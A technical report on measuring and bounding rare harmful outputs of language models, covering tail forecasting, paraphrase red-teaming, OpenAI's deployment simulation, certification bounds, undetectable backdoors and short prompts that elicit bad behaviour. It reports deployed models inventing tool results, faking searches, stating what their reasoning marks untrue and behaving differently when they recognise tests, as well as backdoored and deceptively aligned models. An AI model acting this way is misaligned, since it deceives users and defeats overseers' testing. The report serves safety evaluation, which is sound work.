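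They also tried using the forecasts to plan red teaming. To find the single prompt with the highest r, a tester with a fixed budget could use Claude 3.5 Haiku to write many cheap prompts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 10 to 100 times fewer. Over 223 combinations of budget and cost, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

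None of these tests extended the line by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But with a set of 1,000 prompts, the ten fitted points span only one order of magnitude in rarity, and reaching a billion prompts means extending the line by six more.

### Forecasts from sampled estimates on paraphrases

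Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance sampling estimates of r. Their prompts came from the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Grok-3 refused to reword four of them and wrote 25 paraphrases of each of the other 309, which gave 7,725 prompts.

Paraphrasing alone could change r by orders of magnitude. For the request about demeaning people because of their gender, the riskiest of the 25 paraphrases raised Phi-4's estimate from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ and Qwen2.5-7B's from zero to 0.14. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but fresh samples supported the finding. Across 100 requests, the share with at least one harmful output in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 when the researchers replaced each request with its riskiest paraphrase.

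They then put a random 30% of the paraphrases into an evaluation set and the other 70% into a deployment set. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation prompts with r at or below a threshold τ. The forecast for n new prompts is

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{i\le n} r(x_i)>\tau\Big]=1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts have r above τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues report that this calculation matched the deployment set well at a range of thresholds.

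This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses the measured shares directly, without fitting a tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest r in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Because the researchers split the paraphrases at random, practically every request had some of its 25 paraphrases in each set, so the test covered only new wordings of known requests.

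Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by fitting the line to importance sampling estimates, but they didn't test this. The line depends on the ten highest estimates, so its height and slope could change if the proposal distribution gives too little probability to some harmful outputs and makes risky prompts look safe.

### Where the forecast errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast for the riskiest deployment prompt into parts. Apart from a remainder that shrinks for many distributions as the evaluation set grows, there are three:

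$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}\;\approx\; T+C-G$$

The rank term T is noise from using a finite number of prompts. Its distribution is the same for every model, except for the scale of the tail. The curvature term C is positive if the scores level off as rarity increases and negative if they accelerate. The occupancy term G is zero or positive and appears when the deployment set contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks, like the unusual format in the earlier example.

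The noise in T doesn't average to zero. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 event. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, their true rarities are about one in 1,800 and one in 105. The fit therefore spreads the rise in scores over too narrow a range of rarity, which makes the line too steep. This may partly explain why about two thirds of the worst-query forecasts in the original tests were too high. Assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores removes the bias but not the scatter.

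However, a developer can't rely on the forecast being too high. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the risk as the probability that the response begins with a word from a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

### Training a model to be forecastable

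No method can forecast rare risky prompts from common ones if the common ones carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part that stands in for the evaluation set and a large part that stands in for the deployment set. They fit the line to the small part, compare it with the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference.

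Training could also reduce this difference by making the model riskier, such as by raising the scores of common prompts until the line reaches the rare ones. This happened in a trial with no safeguards and a fixed split, where the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore lets a prompt influence training only when the change would lower that prompt's score.

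The main test was a password game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret password and tells it not to reveal it. Here r is the probability that the model's next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. On passwords held out from training, the method reduced the squared forecast error for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training the model directly to lower its risk. Both kinds of training lowered the highest failure probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

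Real prompts were harder, and in the first runs on toxic ones from WildChat, both kinds of training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, which penalises changes to the model more carefully, kept the replies normal and reduced the forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

Because these scores depend on a single token, a model could learn to fail one token later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a model with 4 billion parameters by sampling 8,064 longer continuations. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, and the held-out prompts were always of the same kinds as the training prompts. Training also requires a deployment-sized set of scored prompts, so it is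 worthwhile mainly when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take their prompts from real use. Their team at OpenAI estimated how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT with this procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
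2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for the judge, a GPT-5 model, and use its counts as the forecast for every kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

In this report's terms, each truncated conversation is a prompt with one sampled output, so the counts estimate the average of r over D. The method does not extrapolate to rarer prompts.

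The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, with about 1.3 million conversations in total. It left out business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
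| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

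The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well. The simulation's forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The worst forecast, for the browser trick, was 21 times too low. A rate of 1.7 corresponds to only about three responses among the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

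To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own conversations. Because the prompts were exactly right, any remaining difference from the actual rate had to come from the simulated environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product, and have since corrected the mismatch.

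Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking at them, the team found two errors in the baselines, and correcting these made the comparison less favourable to their method. They suggest that developers publish such forecasts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, and later report how accurate the forecasts were.

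Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that a model is less likely to take them for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and r for the test prompt is then a poor guide to r in use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

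Agents are harder to simulate, because the new model may run commands that the old one never ran, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the commands. When the simulator had no other information, a judge that saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past commands and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

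Outside researchers, who have no access to recent ChatGPT conversations, can use WildChat instead. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the ChatGPT conversations.

Replaying old conversations can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculate that if a new kind of misbehaviour had a rate above about 3 in 100,000, a sample of 700,000 conversations would almost certainly contain at least ten examples, enough to discover it if their search never misses anything that appears ten times. A failure that happens once in 10 million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million responses, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would happen about 250 times daily. Williams and colleagues propose importance sampling over prompts, favouring the conversations most likely to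 go wrong. But reweighting old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on a new tool or a new use missing from them.

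## What can be claimed about every prompt

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for one prompt that works and then sending it again and again. To rule that out, a developer would have to show that

$$r(x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

where ε is a small level such as 10⁻³. In other words, the largest r(x) over all possible prompts must be at most ε. A bound on the average of r, or a forecast for the riskiest of a million typical prompts, doesn't establish this.

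### Testing every prompt

The direct approach is to list all the prompts and sample each one n times. If a prompt has r above ε, the chance that all its outputs are clean is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. With M prompts on the list, the chance that any prompt above the limit passes the test is therefore at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

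$$n\approx\frac{\ln(20M)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a single prompt, this is the rule of three. The number of outputs per prompt grows only with the logarithm of M, but the total is M times as large. For ε = 10⁻³:

| Prompts on the list | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 million |
| 1 million | 16,800 | 16.8 billion |
| 10⁹⁴ | 219,000 | 2 × 10⁹⁹ |

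The last row covers all 50,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁴) possible 20-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each prompt needs only 73 times as many outputs as it would if it were the only one tested, but there are too many prompts to sample even one output from each.

The method works when users can't type freely. Suppose a company's summarising tool has three menus, for 20 kinds of document, 10 audiences and 50 languages, and the documents are a fixed set of company forms, one of each kind. That makes 10,000 prompts, and certifying all of them at 10⁻³ takes about 122 million outputs, not much more than measuring a single r of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%. Adding a text box that accepts five tokens multiplies the number of prompts by 3 × 10²³. Letting the conversation continue also breaks the method, because the next prompt would contain the model's random first answer.

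The union bound matters most when the developer removes the prompts that fail and releases the rest. Suppose all 1,000 prompts on a menu have r just above 10⁻³ and each is tested on 3,000 outputs. About 50 will pass by luck, and every prompt on the released menu will be above the limit. With 9,900 outputs each, the chance that any prompt passes is about 5%.

If the developer removes nothing and every output is clean, 3,000 outputs per prompt are enough to support the claim that no prompt has r above 10⁻³. If the claim were false, at least one prompt would have had less than a 5% chance of producing only clean outputs. But a long list of prompts is unlikely to produce only clean outputs. If all 1,000 prompts had r = 10⁻⁴, well within the limit, the three million outputs would contain about 300 failures.

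### From an average to single prompts

A tester who can't list the prompts can still bound the average of r over a distribution D. The average is the sum of D(x)r(x) over all prompts, and no term in the sum can exceed the total. So if the average is at most a,

$$r(x)\le\frac{a}{D(x)}$$

If a model gives one output to each of ten million fresh prompts and none is harmful, then a = 3 × 10⁻⁷. For a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic, r is then at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. For a prompt with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less, the bound is at least 1, so it rules out no value of r.

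The inequality adds nothing to what the tester could learn from the copies of x in the sample. A prompt with D(x) = 10⁻⁴ appears about 1,000 times among the ten million, always with a clean output, so the rule of three gives r(x) ≤ 3 × 10⁻³, the same bound as the inequality. When the expected number of copies is about three or fewer, the inequality's upper limit on r(x) is at least 1, which rules nothing out. Most real messages are unique, so it gives no useful bound for them.

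The same reasoning works for groups of prompts. If one prompt in 100 is in Portuguese, the average of r over Portuguese prompts is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, though a single Portuguese prompt could still produce a harmful output every time.

The bound also extends to changes in traffic. If the deployment distribution D′ never makes any prompt more than κ times as likely as D does, the average of r over D′ is at most κa. If κ is 100, the bound rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. For an attacker who sends only the prompt x, κ = 1/D(x), which gives the bound for a single prompt again. If one message in 1,000 comes from people whose prompts D never produces, the bound can't fall below 0.1%, however many clean outputs the tester collects from D.

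A value for κ is hard to justify because it has to hold for prompts that appear in neither the test set nor the logs. Kaur points out that without such a link between the two distributions, a test that finds no harmful outputs places no limit on harm in deployment. The model might fail on one kind of prompt that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of the traffic.

Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages. This shows a gap between the benchmarks and those messages but doesn't measure κ. Most of the users' messages were ordinary, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks could be much closer to real attacks, of which no large public collection seems to exist.

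### Testing a grid of similar prompts

Engineers often test a system at a grid of points and rely on its behaviour changing little between them. Doing the same for prompts would require a known limit on how much r can differ between similar prompts.

Suppose that changing one token could change r by at most a factor of ten. A 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, so a grid with a test point within one token of every prompt would need at least 10⁸⁸ points. A grid that only had to come within five tokens of every prompt would still need about 2 × 10⁶⁶ points, and r would have to be below 10⁻⁸ at each point to guarantee that it is below 10⁻³ for the prompts around it.

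Grouping prompts by meaning would give a far smaller grid. The paraphrase test by Angell and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows why this fails. None of the paraphrases was written to get round the safety training. These are their importance sampling estimates for two of the requests:

| Request | Model | r, original wording | r, riskiest of 25 paraphrases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
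| Demeaning people because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 300 million times |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10,000 times |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | – |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 times |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million times |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,250 times |

In the first row, a tester who knew that the original wording had r = 5.0 × 10⁻¹² could not have concluded that a paraphrase had r below 10⁻³.

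The estimates for the original wordings are much less certain than those for the paraphrases. A rate of 0.19 usually shows up in a handful of plain outputs, but plain sampling can't check a rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², and importance sampling tends to underestimate the rate when the proposal misses a kind of failure. The true increases may therefore be smaller, but they would still be large. If 10,000 plain outputs to the xenophobia request had all been clean, its r could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴, and Phi-4's riskiest paraphrase would still fail more than 600 times as often. Plain sampling also supports the general pattern. Among 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the share with at least one harmful output in 100 attempts rose from 17% to 64% when Angell and colleagues used the riskiest paraphrase. The full range of r among wordings with the same meaning is probably wider still, because 25 paraphrases are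 a tiny part of the possible wordings.

### Models with a secret trigger

Besides the number of prompts, a second obstacle is that a model can pass every test a tester is able to run and still fail on some prompt. Suppose a model never produces a harmful output unless the prompt contains one particular string of 128 random bits, in which case it always does. Ten million test prompts, each containing a random string of this length, would include the right string with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³². The average of r over all prompts of this kind is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, but the largest r is 1.

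Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove much stronger versions of this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model give a chosen answer. Anyone with the secret key can then get an application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

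The first construction, which works for any classifier, uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether the input carries a valid signature and switches its answer if it does. A tester who can only query the model can't find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, and seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester make a new one.

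In the second construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. No efficient procedure can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester can read all the weights and the training data.

This also limits certificates. Suppose an honest training method produced a classifier that no small change to the input could fool. A backdoored version could be fooled by a small change to any input, yet no efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart. An efficient certification method that is never wrong would have to reject the backdoored classifier, and therefore the honest one too.

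These theorems assume that the trainer is dishonest, that the tester has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The second construction covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. A developer who trained a language model in-house, using known data and untampered random numbers, isn't in the bank's position.

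Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a partial reply for language models. Many backdoor attacks poison the training data with examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. Kaneko shows that a trigger rule planted only through the labels of such examples can't be cryptographically hidden, because the model has to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples could repeat the training and get a model that follows the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails too.

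Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the learnable case, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 triggers, the attacked models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

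The defender in these tests received labelled triggers, which a tester checking a new model before release doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing program to search for triggers using the weights. When a trigger needed one or two particular phrases to appear together, the defender learned the rule as easily as with true labels. When a trigger needed ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The program was also told which bad response to look for, which a tester usually doesn't know. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors planted by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers, the methods Goldwasser and colleagues use.

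### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

A secret trigger is hard to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that many rare behaviours have short triggers that are easy to construct. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two parts:

$$P=\alpha\,P_-+(1-\alpha)\,P_+$$

P₋ writes badly behaved text and P₊ writes well-behaved text. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the balance. After a prompt s, the weight on the bad part is

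$$\frac{\alpha\,P_-(s)}{\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)}$$

so a prompt that the bad part is much more likely to write moves the model towards it. If each sentence of the prompt is on average e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊ (averaging the logarithm), the odds of the bad part grow by about that factor with every sentence. With α = 10⁻⁸ and β = 5:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight on the bad part |
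|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 0.00015% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). Their main theorem states that if the bad part has an average score of at most γ whatever the prompt, some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + η. If a judge gives every harmful sentence −1 and every other sentence +1, the average score is 1 − 2r, so a score below −0.7 means that r is above 85%.

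Safety training that lowers α is a weak defence here, because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. In the example, reducing α from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ adds fewer than four sentences. Placing a safety instruction before the user's text increases the required length in proportion to the length of the instruction. Drawing N outputs and showing only the best-behaved one adds (ln N)/β sentences.

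To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of P₋, since nobody can extract P₋ itself. They then prompted the ordinary model with text sampled from this copy. For the trait they called agreeableness, the ordinary model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. A standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. For the models and traits they tested, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With η = 0.1, that gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences.

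Wolf and colleagues state their result for any behaviour that the model has a non-zero probability of showing, provided the model fits their framework. Any distribution can be split into a good part and a bad part, but the theorem also requires the bad part to behave badly after every prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good part however long the text gets. If a model writes a harmful sentence once in a billion outputs through an unlucky draw and then carries on normally, the theorem doesn't apply, because the sentence doesn't come from a lasting bad part. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version in which the difference between the parts fades slowly with length, but the parts must still differ.

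The theorem has three further limits. It applies only to the next sentence, not to a whole answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that developers could in theory get around it by refusing long prompts, although a limit of seven sentences would rule out most uses. The theorem also assumes a fixed model that answers directly, so it doesn't cover a system that checks the output before showing it.

The theorem implies that a small r for one prompt is not enough to support a claim about every prompt. If a direct request has r = 10⁻¹², the model might be incapable of the behavior, or it might have a bad part with a tiny α. The estimate is the same in both cases, but in the second, adding a few sentences to the prompt would bring r close to 1.

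### Certificates for restricted families

A certificate is possible if the developer restricts what users can send, as with the menu of 10,000 prompts, or what the system can return. Goldwasser and colleagues offer another approach for classifiers, in which the system adds random noise to each input before classifying it, so that small differences between inputs get lost. This neutralises a backdoor that depends on small changes, provided the noise is somewhat larger than the changes. But an attacker who knows how much noise the system adds can design a backdoor that survives it.

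A similar trick for text gives a bound that is too weak to be useful. Suppose the system deletes each token of the prompt with probability 0.9 before the model receives it. If two prompts of the same length differ in one token, the model receives the same input whenever the system deletes that token, so their failure rates can differ by at most 0.1. Even if testing showed that one prompt's failure rate was below 10⁻⁶, the bound would guarantee only that the other's was below about 0.1. To guarantee a rate of around 10⁻⁶ for the other prompt, the system would have to delete 99.9999% of tokens.

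Restricting the output is simpler. If a support assistant can only choose among 200 fixed replies, and each is harmless whatever the question, then r(x) = 0 for every prompt. A system that runs the judge on each answer and withholds the flagged ones also has r(x) = 0 for every prompt, when measured by that judge. Harmful outputs that the judge misses still reach the user, and an attacker can look for prompts that produce them.

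### What a search for the worst prompt can show

Red teaming gives a lower bound on the largest r over all prompts, because the largest r is at least as high as the r of any prompt it finds. Suppose a search finds a prompt, and 45 of 100 fresh outputs to it are harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that prompt's r starts at 35%, so the largest r is at least 35%.

One such prompt disproves the claim that r(x) is below 10⁻³ everywhere. A failed search doesn't prove the claim, and how much evidence it provides depends on the search. Kaur compares the chance q₁ that the search finds a failure if the model is unsafe with the chance q₀ that it reports one if the model is acceptable. A search that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by

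$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A tester using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, a failed search divides the odds by only 1.5, although the attack breaks unsafe models just as often. Kaur therefore argues that an attack's success rate, which most reports give, doesn't show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

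Two mistakes inflate this evidence. The first is counting every prompt in an adaptive search as a separate trial. If an expert writes 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, that is one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. The second mistake is assuming a value for q₁ instead of measuring it. Measuring q₁ requires a model known to be unsafe in the relevant way, and the measured value is too high if the model under test detects the test and behaves better. For a model with a cryptographic trigger, q₁ is no higher than q₀, so a failed search provides no evidence about the trigger.

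Kaur also compares a clean test with a single failure, for claims about a rate. Take 520 prompts and two possible failure rates, one twice the other:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | Divides the odds of the higher rate by 14 | Divides them by 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.95 |

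In the first row, even one failure favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. A test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one failure when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence when it is below that. With at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate unless that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

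These figures apply to independent prompts, but benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. If each template produced 25 prompts, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts would give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

### Estimates from the model's internals

Every method so far requires someone to send the dangerous prompt, or one like it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) post about Wu and Hilton's experiments, describes a way to avoid this. It is mainly about deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training and look for signs of deployment before misbehaving. The tester would build a prompt distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment prompt at least a tiny probability, then estimate the average of r over it.

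Because r(x) ≤ a/D(x), the average a must be very small to certify an unlikely prompt. Suppose each token of a 20-token prompt has probability 0.1 under the wide distribution, so the prompt has probability 10⁻²⁰. To certify r ≤ 10⁻³ for this prompt, the average must be at most 10⁻²³. Plain sampling would need 3 × 10²³ outputs, all harmless, to establish that, and importance sampling works only if it finds prompts that produce harmful outputs.

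ARC hopes instead to calculate such averages from a model's activations, as Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method does, without finding a failing prompt. For example, if the model with the secret 128-bit trigger stores only a scrambled version of it, nobody can work out the trigger from the weights. But an analyst who found the part of the network that checks for the trigger could treat the check as random, as in Wu and Hilton's hash example, and calculate that about one string in 3 × 10³⁸ passes. The analyst would then know that the model has a harmful branch, even though no one could produce a prompt that activates it.

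The second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues limits this approach. They prove that, for the simple models it covers, no efficient method can detect the backdoor. An efficient calculation that gave a higher failure rate for the backdoored model than for the honest one would detect it, so no such calculation exists. This means no method of this kind can work for every model, though one might still work for models that a developer trained honestly. Existing evidence is far from showing that one does, since the smallest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's tests were fourteen orders of magnitude above the 10⁻²³ in the example.
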